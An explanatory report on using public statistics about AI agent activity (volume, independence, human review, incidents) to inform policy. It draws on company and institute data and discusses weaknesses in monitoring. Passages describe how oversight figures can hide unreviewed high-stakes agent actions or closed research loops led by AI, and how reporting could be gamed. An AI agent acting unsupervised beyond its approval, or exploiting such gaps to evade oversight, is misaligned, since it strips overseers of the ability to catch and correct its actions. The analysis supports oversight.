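# Public statistics on AI agent activity as a guide for policy, and the objections to them

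## What agent activity statistics are and how they are meant to inform policy

Agent activity statistics are aggregate figures on how much AI agents do, how independently they do it, and how much of it people check. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Some AI companies already publish such figures about their own agents, but each chooses its own method and timing. Some researchers, companies and officials want regular, public figures that can be compared across companies, more like official statistics on prices or employment. They hope these figures would help people notice early if they are losing control of what agents do, and help governments write better labor, liability and safety rules. Critics reply that the figures are too coarse, come too late, or become paperwork that changes nothing.

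### An agent that books a trip

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as a system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. For example, an agent asked to get a traveler to a conference in Lisbon for under $1,500 could search for flights, compare hotels, fill in the passenger details and pay with a stored card. A chatbot that only recommended flights would not be an agent, because it would leave every action to the traveler.

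Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts on the world, the longer-term its goals are, and the less instruction it needs on how to reach them. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, also describes a spectrum, in the absence of a consensus definition. A spectrum describes the technology more accurately, but a statistician has to decide what to count, and the tool test gives a yes-or-no answer. However, that test counts a calendar assistant and an agent running a month-long research project as one agent each.

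Unsupervised activity means agent actions that no person approved beforehand or watched as they happened. If an agent booking a trip stops at the payment page and the traveler approves the purchase, the payment is supervised. If the traveler has switched on automatic approval and gone to bed, the same agent with the same tools makes the payment unsupervised. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the general point that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it and cannot be determined from a list of its tools.

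Human oversight is people's actual ability to notice, stop and correct what agents do. Oversight and supervision can each exist without the other. A traveler who taps "approve" without reading completes a formal step but oversees nothing. A traveler who lets the agent buy a ticket unsupervised keeps a good deal of oversight if an alert arrives at once and the purchase can be canceled within a day. Anthropic found something similar among users of its coding agent. Experienced users let more actions through without approval and also interrupted the agent more often. The company interprets this as a shift from approving steps to watching and intervening, though it concedes that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more correction. A rise in unsupervised activity therefore does not by itself mean that oversight has fallen.

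### Four kinds of figure

| Kind of figure | What it counts | In the travel example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of activity | Actions, running time or text processed | Bookings that agents made this month | Whether anyone was watching |
| Degree of independence | How much of a task agents carry without direction | Share of trips that agents planned and paid for from a single request | Whether the traveler could still have stepped in |
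| Human checking | How much people examine, and how well | Share of bookings that someone read before payment; share of planted errors that they caught | How much harm the missed errors do |
| Consequences | Incidents, losses, changes in work | Wrong or unauthorized bookings | How many more went unreported |

Volume is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative about oversight. China's national count of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, passed 500 trillion a day by June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). That total covers all use of AI models, not just use by agents. Even a count limited to agents would show more activity from an agent that tries a broken payment page forty times than from one that succeeds on the first try.

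Researchers have proposed rating independence by automation level, from AL0, where people do all of a task, to AL5, where AI finds and completes the task alone. Another measure is how long an agent works before it stops or a person interrupts it. Anthropic uses this measure but calls it imperfect, since a faster model does the same work in less time and so appears less independent.

Statistics on human checking need both a review rate and a detection rate. The review rate is the share of agent activity that a person examines, and the detection rate is the share of deliberately planted errors that monitors or reviewers catch in a controlled test. If staff at a travel office spend two seconds checking each booking an agent makes, the review rate is 100%, but they may still miss most wrong dates.

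Policymakers care most about consequences, which are also the hardest to count fairly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues agent failures by how autonomous the agent was. Totals from its main records show that 54% of cases with a fully autonomous agent had real consequences, against 8% of cases where the agent was only an assistant. This gap may overstate the danger of autonomy, because most of the assistant cases came from researchers disclosing a weakness before anything happened, while many of the autonomous ones came to light because something had gone wrong. When the registry reweights its full catalogue to a common mix of sources, the figures are 45% for autonomous agents and 42% for assistants. It presents this only as a sensitivity check, but the change shows how much the way cases surface can affect the result.

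A catalogue of incidents also doesn't show how often they occur relative to exposure, the amount of agent activity in which they could have occurred. Calculating that rate requires dividing the number of incidents by exposure. Measuring exposure is probably the best use for volume figures, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues for combining usage and incident data in this way.

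### Where the idea came from

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, made the general case before today's kind of agents were widely used. They argued that governments used regular data to manage inflation and plan roads, but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time so that changes become visible. For example, a single count of agent bookings is a measurement, but it must be repeated, say every month, to count as monitoring and give early warning. Their suggested pilot projects included tracking the deployment of AI for particular economic tasks and recording cases of harm nationally.

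Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to study what an ordinary customer could see, without privileged access to company information. That works for testing a commercial face recognition system but works badly for measuring unsupervised activity, because the records of who approved what are in company logs and on users' machines. Current proposals therefore call for more information from companies than the original did. The 2021 paper also predicted that if governments did not act, private interests would fund measurement that served their own ends. Much of the detailed data on agents now comes from the companies that sell them, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, is a co-author of its study of agent autonomy. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that, as of May 2026, Anthropic was also planning monthly reports on how AI is reshaping work.

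The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) examined how the government in Britain could monitor AI. Chan and colleagues then addressed the same question for agents. They used "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, where, why and how, and assessed three ways to get it: identifiers that reveal an agent's presence, real-time monitoring, and logs for later study.

Identifiers lead most directly to statistics. Each time the travel agent contacts an airline or a bank, the company running it would attach a marker identifying it as an AI agent. The recipient could then refuse the request or take extra care. Chan adds, in a blog summary of *Visibility into AI Agents*, that aggregated identifiers could help measure the overall level of agent activity across domains. Such a total would count the ticket purchase as agent activity, but it would not show whether a person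 approved the purchase unless the marker recorded that too.

The measures also reduce privacy, since a log of bookings reveals where people go. Chan suggests confining them to high-stakes areas such as finance and law, or recording only which tool an agent used. Recording less protects the traveler but makes the statistics less detailed. Chan and colleagues wanted more work on the measures and their side effects before they were adopted.

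### The argument in four premises

The case for public figures runs as follows:

1. Agents take over work gradually, so no single event announces the change.
2. No single user or company sees the total.
3. Public figures would show it. *The objection that the figures are too coarse attacks this premise.*
4. Policymakers would act better for having them. *The objections about lag and about symbolic compliance attack this premise.*

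The evidence that agents are taking over work is strongest inside the AI companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe a gradual process in which agents take on the execution of AI research, then the review of other agents' work, and eventually the decisions about what to do. The pressure to hand over more work comes from whichever step is slowest, and as agents improve, each remaining human step takes up a larger share of the time. If planning a trip takes an hour, skipping a one-minute approval saves less than 2% of the time, but if an agent plans the trip in ten seconds, skipping the approval saves 86%. This gradual process can be fast. By Anthropic's own estimate, the share of its AI research and development that its agents lead rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August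 2026. Outside the AI companies the evidence is thinner. Stein found a marked shift toward tools that let agents act rather than read or analyze, but software development accounted for nine-tenths of the downloads.

The most secure premise is that nobody sees the total. The traveler sees one trip, and the airline sees its own bookings but may not know that an agent made them. The company running the agent sees only its own customers' activity, and often only part of it. For example, Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into one session, or tell whether a person later checks the result. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, describes the same fragmentation among developers, many of whom control the model or the surrounding software but not both. Agents that people run on their own hardware may not be visible to any company.

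The total matters because some harms are visible only in aggregate. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. Each employer would see a series of plausible hires, and a bias in the agent might become apparent only to someone comparing many employers.

This does not mean that the figures must be public. Pistillo and colleagues would accept confidential reports to government as well as published ones, and a regulator could add up the figures from confidential reports. The argument for publication must depend on what outsiders would do with the figures, such as checking them, comparing companies, or pressing a reluctant government to act.

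Whether the figures show a change depends on how detailed their categories are. National figures could show that people approve 90% of agents' bookings, even if one large travel firm approves none. Critics who call the statistics too coarse have cases like this in mind. More detailed categories might answer their objection, but they would take more effort and reduce privacy somewhat.

The claim that policymakers would act better with these statistics is the least tested, and its main support is analogy. Whittlestone and Clark point to inflation data and to medical data in the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* makes the comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors how medicines perform in the population and adds warning labels. Those systems have an agency with the power to respond and some agreement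 on which numbers are bad. Agent statistics so far have neither the agency nor the agreement. Chan grants that information is not enough to reduce risk without effective ways of acting on it.

The lag objection is that a figure, even if accurate, will arrive after the decision it should have informed. The objection is stronger when the reporting lag (the time between agent activity and the publication of figures that include it) is longer and when agents take over faster. Symbolic compliance means doing what a rule formally requires, such as filing a report, without serving the rule's purpose. For example, a company could publish its review rate every quarter while its reviewers approve everything, and a ministry could file the report without acting on it.

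### Advocates, critics and existing official figures

In the most specific current proposal, Pistillo and colleagues want a US body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a common standard for what leading AI companies report about their internal agents, with independent checks. They also note that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels. Stein suggests that regulators could track public agent tools. For robots and other physical systems, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes standard reports on where autonomous systems operate, for how many hours, and how they affect the workforce. Anthropic supports more monitoring of agents in use but opposes rules that would make a person approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that position, though its data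 on experienced users provide some support for it.

Several of the critics who address agent figures directly also want better ones. Pistillo and colleagues, again the clearest case, fault counts of code and agent working time for measuring quantity rather than quality, and warn that company-wide averages can conceal lines of research that agents already run from end to end. Anthropic says its own reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. An article in Tech Policy Press raises a more practical doubt about the checking that some of the statistics would describe. It says that automated monitors are expensive, that many of their flags (marks on activity that may need a person's attention) are false alarms, and that human reviewers cannot keep up.

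Other critics write about AI oversight or transparency in general. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, argues that regulated firms know far more than their regulators, and that even AI developers are still learning what their systems can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is about agents, but it discusses incident reports rather than activity statistics. It predicts that worries about reputation will keep the most instructive failures private. The charge of symbolic compliance is also part of this wider debate, and for now it rests on experience with other disclosure rules, because existing law mostly does not require agent activity statistics.

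No government appears to publish a regular, society-wide series on unsupervised agent activity. Fortune (2026) reported that China's National Data Administration discloses a national token count, which measures only volume. In the United States, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey that measures, every two weeks, the share of businesses using AI. That share was between 17% and 20% in the six months to May 2026. It does not distinguish a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot from one whose agents pay its suppliers.

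*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) examines statements by Australian government agencies that cover whether AI may significantly affect the public without human review, but only for the government's own systems. In Britain, Stein's work included a trial with the financial authorities to track tools that let agents make transactions. The trial relied on download counts, which do not show whether any agent used the tools.

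## Choosing what to count: the figures that exist

Policymakers can start from existing figures on agent activity. Some cover agents that people use across society, and these matter for jobs, consumer protection and liability. Anthropic has studied its customers, and the UK AI Security Institute has counted the tools that developers publish for agents. Other figures cover agents inside AI companies, and these matter mainly for judging whether people still direct the development of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have measured how much of their own research is done by agents. Anthropic has published both kinds of figures, and the two are easy to confuse.

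### Working time and approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Because Anthropic makes both the agent and the model behind it, it can follow a session from the first request to the last. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed each turn, meaning one uninterrupted stretch of work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

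The growth was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so the company thinks better models were only part of the cause. It thinks users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. If that is right, a government that reviewed agents only when a new model came out would miss some growth in independence between releases. The figure is not evidence that typical use changed. It also slipped after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users changed the mix of sessions and that people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks, but it could not separate these causes.

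By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. A statistical office would need both figures, because it would report that people were giving the agent more freedom if it collected only the first, and that they were stepping in more if it collected only the second. It would also need to know the default setting, because if Anthropic made automatic approval the default, the approval figure would rise immediately even if everyone watched as carefully as before.

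In a separate analysis of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions alone could mean that the agent needed less correction or that staff had stopped checking its work. The rising success rate favors the first explanation. However, Claude judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with human judges.

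### Why Anthropic cannot follow other companies' agents

Many agents that run on Claude belong to other companies, which reach the model through Anthropic's API, a channel for requests from one program to another. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent. Its software sends Claude a request for the next step, and Claude returns an instruction to search for flights to Lisbon. The company's software runs the search and sends the results back in a new request. This repeats until the agent has paid for the ticket. Anthropic receives these as separate requests, mixed with those from thousands of other customers, so it cannot reliably link them into sessions. The travel company can link them because its software runs the whole process, and it also knows whether the traveler pressed "approve" before the payment.

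Anthropic therefore analyzed individual tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as a search or a payment. It drew a random sample of 998,481 calls and had Claude classify them. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls with complex goals, compared with 87% of calls for the simplest tasks. Anthropic's staff checked the method and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but sometimes classified a call as involving a person when it did not, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

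A share of tool calls is also different from a share of agents. Imagine nine booking agents that each make two calls with a traveler watching, and one coding agent that makes 82 calls with nobody watching. People are supervising 90% of the agents but only 18% of the calls. Anthropic warns that its sample overrepresents work with many steps, like software development. Calls may be the better unit for measuring exposure, since each call is a chance for something to go wrong. But finding out how many businesses let agents run unattended requires a count of businesses or agents.

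Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A policymaker who ranked activities by autonomy alone would put the trading first and might overlook the medical records. Claude assigned the scores using its general judgment, without fixed criteria for each level, and some people would surely dispute a risk of 2.2 for automated trading. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions with each other. Anthropic also could not tell whether any of the trades were real or part of a test.

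A policymaker could conclude from Anthropic's data that people were involved in most agent actions, but probably in fewer than three-quarters, among one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. The data do not support the same conclusion about agents in general or about any one country.

### Counting tools instead of agents

The UK AI Security Institute found a way to study agents from every provider without asking companies for their records. Stein counted the tools that developers publish for agents under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. To let agents read a calendar or make a payment, a developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers them one or more tools. Stein searched public collections of these programs, mainly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates,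 entries without a clear list of tools and anything that was not a real server left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

In a summary for the institute, Stein puts the total a year earlier at about 5,000. That growth shows how fast developers have been building for agents. But the total is cumulative and includes tools nobody uses any more, so it would keep rising even if developers published fewer new ones each month.

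Stein divided the tools into three classes by what they let agents do. Perception tools read or fetch data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyze data or help an agent plan. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. A Claude model assigned the classes. As a check, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labeled 100 tools each, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

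Some of that agreement would occur by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these three classes scored 0.7. The score was only about 0.3 when people sorted tools by type of work, or by whether the tools gave agents access to a confined setting or an open one such as the whole web. A government that had to begin with a single category could more reliably classify tools by whether they act than by which industry they serve.

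Action tools grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (The institute's summary gives 24% as the starting point, which makes little difference to the trend.) Among published tools, however, 36% can act and about half only read data. The most downloaded tools are those that let an agent act, especially by controlling a browser or a whole computer. The share of downloads is probably closer to actual use than the share of published tools, but Stein could match only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, to download records. Tools that companies host remotely or copy privately do not appear at all. Stein thinks the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

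The method is most useful to a regulator for deciding where to look. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, and many of them were built for cryptocurrency. A financial authority could reasonably conclude that developers expect agents to handle money, and could start asking banks and exchanges what they see. It could not tell from this count how much money agents move or how often a person approves the payment.

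This series may also become less reliable as agents improve. The share of new servers with signs that AI helped write them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein points out that if agents can write dependable tools on the spot, there might be less need for public ones. The count could then fall even as agents did more.

A national series would need data by country, and the study has little of it. Stein could identify where downloads came from for 528 servers that offer action tools, using internet addresses recorded by one of the two download sites. About half of those downloads came from the United States. The site's users are mainly Western, so the figures probably understate activity in China.

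Stein also compared the tool data with other companies' figures, and the share of computer and mathematical work varied widely by source. It made up 30% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, and 52% of use of Anthropic's API. It made up 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and 92% of downloads of public agent tools. Less than 2% of workers worldwide have jobs of this kind. The sources count different things among different users, so if a government chose one of them to measure where agents work, that choice would determine much of the result.

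### The automation-level scale

Inside AI companies, the most discussed figures use automation levels. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that wanted a list of AI research and development tasks comparable to O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks. Envisioning, a secondary source, gives their six categories as deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Epoch AI's staff based the list on published literature and brainstorming, and called it a first attempt. They rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automated it.

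At AL1 and AL2, AI gives limited help. Pistillo and colleagues describe AL3, "AI collaborates", as agents doing large parts of the work under close direction while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At AL4, "AI leads", an agent does most of the task from a general instruction and a person supervises.

A traveler who plans the trip to Lisbon by picking each flight and hotel from the agent's lists is at AL3, and one who gives the agent dates and a budget, then looks over the finished plan, is at AL4. The levels differ in who makes the choices along the way, and this is often unclear from the records. If the traveler picked each flight but always took the agent's first suggestion, two careful raters could easily disagree about the level.

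### Anthropic's figures on its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to itself, just after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading AI companies to coordinate on slowing down. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other companies could take the same measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The most important figure for judging whether human oversight is weakening is the number of agent actions a person reviews.

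*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the fullest account of how Anthropic measured automation. Anthropic sampled internal work records, messages and other documents from July 2026 and used them to list about 15,000 research and development tasks. It arranged the tasks into a tree of 542 groups, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

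This method produced the estimate that AI leads 26% of the company's research and development. In August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous (AL5). The company describes the measurements as a prototype.

Claude therefore did most of the rating of its own role. This made it practical to cover thousands of tasks, but it is unclear how closely the ratings would match those of informed people. In the February study, Claude's known mistakes made human involvement look more common than it was. Similar mistakes here would make the 26% figure too low. But rating a whole task is different from classifying one tool call, so the errors could instead make the figure too high. Anthropic or an outside evaluator could test this fairly cheaply by having people who did the work rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

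The increase from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the scale sets the boundaries between levels. If 100 equally important tasks start with one at AL4 and 99 at AL3, and 25 of the AL3 tasks move up one level, the share that AI leads rises from 1% to 26%, but the average level rises by only a quarter of a step. Anthropic's real tasks may have moved differently, but a policymaker can't tell from the headline figures. Publishing the share of work at every level with each update would show how the distribution changed. Even a small average rise like the one in this example would be important, because AL4 is where people stop making most of the decisions within a task.

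Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August. This figure measures volume, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a running agent. Pistillo and colleagues also quote an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the 30,000 included waiting agents at that rate, only about 6,000 would be working at a given moment.

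Outside checks can help, but much of the evidence behind them may stay private. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access to internal data, to monitor measures like these. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, saw a good deal of internal material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. A government that relied on such a check might reasonably trust the evaluator's judgment, but it could not redo the analysis.

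### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI measures agent activity by time. In September 2026 it reported that its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of agent running time, according to *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026). Pistillo and colleagues say that OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the ratio at 5.7. The ratio does not measure output, so 5.7 does not mean that research goes 5.7 times as fast.

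A researcher could match the average of 5.7 with fewer than two agents running day and night, since an eight-hour day times 5.7 is 45.6 hours. Part of any increase could come from researchers leaving agents to work overnight, when people are less likely to be supervising them. The ratio doesn't show how much of the time fell at night, but OpenAI presumably has the records to work it out.

OpenAI also publishes success rates, which help in interpreting running time. Using the November figures, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Some of the 5.7 workdays therefore go into work that fails or that a person has to rescue. These success rates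 are more useful than running time for predicting which jobs researchers will hand over to agents next.

OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) stated that people still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy systems. It also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent use and coding. A policymaker can conclude that agents were doing much more of the work at OpenAI in November than in September, at least as measured by time. Determining whether they were also making more of the decisions would require something like the automation-level scale.

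These figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic estimates a share of work and OpenAI a ratio of hours. Converting Anthropic's 30,000 agents into OpenAI's unit would require the number of researchers, the hours the agents ran and a common rule for counting agents that other agents start. A reporting standard could include all three without making either company reveal what its agents were working on.

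### From company figures to a national series

Figures from inside AI companies are a poor guide to the use of agents elsewhere. Researchers at these companies are unusually skilled at using agents, can use models that the public cannot, and do work that few other people do. A hospital or a shipping firm may come to use agents in the same way later, or never. The 26% at Anthropic is therefore not an estimate of how much work agents lead across the economy. It is better evidence on the narrower question of control over AI development, where a handful of companies account for most of the relevant activity. For that question, a regulator might not need a national series and could ask each company for the same figures.

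The gaps are larger for society as a whole. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, and much of the evidence on customers' agents has the same weakness. Even a company that publishes willingly may change its methods between releases. In its June 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had to revise its data collection because long agent tasks were replacing conversations. Another Anthropic study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, introduced a new framework for describing them. Such changes often improve the research, but a statistical series also needs someone to keep using the old method, or at least to run both for a while.

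The table sorts the figures by kind. The last column lists what a government would have to add to turn them into a national series.

| Kind of figure | Agents inside AI companies | Agents used across society | What a national series would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of activity | About 30,000 agents at a time (Anthropic); 5.7 agent workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | About 177,000 public tools, and downloads for some of them (Stein) | Actual agent use from all major providers, in one unit, by country and industry |
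| Degree of independence | AI leads 26% of research and development (Anthropic); agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help (Udinmwen, on OpenAI) | Longest Claude Code turns over 45 minutes (Anthropic); action tools 65% of downloads (Stein) | A common scale that works outside AI research, with ratings checked by people |
| Human checking | Interventions per session down from 5.4 to 3.3 (Anthropic) | Automatic approval in 20% to over 40% of sessions, interruptions in 5% to 9% of turns, and a person apparently involved in 73% of API calls (Anthropic) | Approval records from the businesses that use agents, and tests of how many errors reviewers catch |
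| Consequences | Researchers write code faster and run more experiments (OpenAI) | 0.8% of API actions appear irreversible, with no record of the harm they did (Anthropic) | Incidents and losses, with matching exposure to turn them into rates |

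## Checking whether a total hides the change that matters

A national series would compress millions of agent actions into a few numbers. Critics call such numbers too coarse for four different reasons. A total can mix trivial actions with serious ones. An average can hide a type of work that agents do by themselves. A volume figure can grow without agents achieving more, or stop growing because it has reached its maximum. And companies can mean different things by "agent" and "autonomous", so nobody can add their figures together. Each problem needs a different remedy, and none fully solves it.

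### Totals that mix trivial and grave actions

Suppose a company's agents take 100 actions a day. Ninety are routine, such as looking up train times, and ten are high-stakes, such as transferring large sums or deleting customer records. Over a year, staff come to review more of the routine actions and far fewer of the high-stakes ones.

| Type of action | Actions per day | Reviewed at the start | Reviewed a year later |
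|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 45 (50%) | 54 (60%) |
| Grave | 10 | 9 (90%) | 4 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 54 (54%) | 58 (58%) |

The number of grave actions that nobody reviews has risen from one a day to six, but a government that saw only the bottom row would think that oversight had improved a little. This can happen without anyone falsifying a figure. A manager under pressure to raise the overall rate can do it most easily by moving reviewers to routine actions, which are quicker to review.

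Publishing separate review rates for routine and grave actions would show the fall. The categories should reflect both how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Buying a nonrefundable $5 ticket is irreversible but trivial. A $50,000 transfer that the bank can recall for a day is serious, but a person could still review it afterward in time to recall it. Actions that are both serious and irreversible need review beforehand, so their review rate matters most.

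The main burden is sorting the actions, and sorting errors do the most damage when grave actions are rare. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, Claude rated only 0.8% as irreversible. If eight of 1,000 actions are truly irreversible, a classifier that catches all eight but mislabels 5% of the rest will put about 58 actions in its "irreversible" category, 50 of them ordinary. If the review rates then change as in the table, the published rate for this category rises from 56% to 57%, even though the share of truly irreversible actions that people review falls from 90% to 40%. (Claude must have mislabeled a smaller share of ordinary calls than this, or its 0.8% would have been much higher, but many of the calls it labeled irreversible could still be ordinary.) Having people check a few hundred actions from the category would reveal the problem with fairly little effort.

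Sorting actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up in small steps. An agent that mistakenly buys 2,000 nonrefundable $5 tickets wastes $10,000, though no single purchase is grave. A reporting rule could add up the amounts for each task, but a company could apply it only if it can link an agent's actions into sessions, and Anthropic often can't.

Sensitive cases can also be removed before anyone calculates a total. *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a research newsletter, describes the AI Observatory, a project that combined seven datasets into 24,521 chatbot conversations, used with the consent of about 5,000 people. Anthropic's filter for work-related use would remove 48% of the data, including a disproportionate share of personal and sensitive uses. That percentage doesn't apply to agents, but anyone who publishes agent statistics will also have to leave some activity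 out. Stating what was left out, and roughly how much, would take very little effort.

### Averages that hide closed loops

Pistillo and colleagues worry most about closed loops, meaning lines of research in which AI leads every task. People could still have a small role in most of a company's work while agents in one area propose, run and judge the experiments that improve the next AI system.

A company might run ten lines of research, each consisting of the same ten tasks, from choosing an experiment to interpreting the result. If AI leads two tasks in every line, it leads 20% of the company's 100 tasks. People lead the other eight tasks in each line, so they have many chances to notice a problem. The company-wide share would also be 20% if AI led all ten tasks in two lines and none in the others.

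A breakdown by type of task may not help. If the two AI-led tasks in the first version vary between lines of research, AI could lead 20% of experiment choices, 20% of coding and so on in both versions. Only a count by line would distinguish them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore ask companies to report automation levels for each category of task and to identify any line in which AI leads everything.

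Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project, published in April 2026, that came close to a closed loop. Agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they designed every experiment themselves. The score was based on the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic estimates that AI led less than 1% of its research and development in February, so this nearly closed loop probably existed while the company-wide share was still small.

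The same project shows a weakness in the proposed remedy. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so AI did not lead every task, and the company would not have had to report the line. A company could also keep a line off the list by leaving one minor task to a person, or by defining its lines so broadly that each includes some human work. A rule that required companies to report how many tasks people still lead in each line, and which ones, would be harder to get around.

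Such detail would reveal more to competitors about what a company is working on. A regulator could receive it in confidence and publish only the number of lines in which people lead fewer than, say, three tasks. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows one way to handle what stays secret. Anthropic could remove confidential material, but METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

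Reporting extremes as well as averages is easier, because companies often have the data already. This was useful for Claude Code, whose longest turns grew while the median hardly changed. But extremes depend on few cases. A company with 2,000 turns has only two above the 99.9th percentile, so one unusual project could change the figure. Extremes also show only the kind of independence being measured. Agents could pass work to each other all night in ten-minute turns, forming a closed loop with no long turn.

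### Volume figures and the dispute over AI-written code

The share of code that AI writes is probably the best-known volume figure from inside AI companies. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he called this "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the 90% figure. Redwood, an AI safety organization, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that people run once and discard. If a government had asked for "the share of code written by AI", either number would have been a defensible answer.

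The two versions later converged. As of May 2026, Anthropic put the share of merged code at over 80%, while its leaders estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. By November the merged share had also passed 90%, according to an Anthropic statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote. The figure is now close to its ceiling. A rise from 90% to 99% would look small on a chart, but it would mean that people's share had fallen by nine-tenths, from 10% to 1%. After that, the figure could barely rise.

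The amount of code produced has no upper limit, but it doesn't measure how much the code is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, argues that it still implies a large gain.

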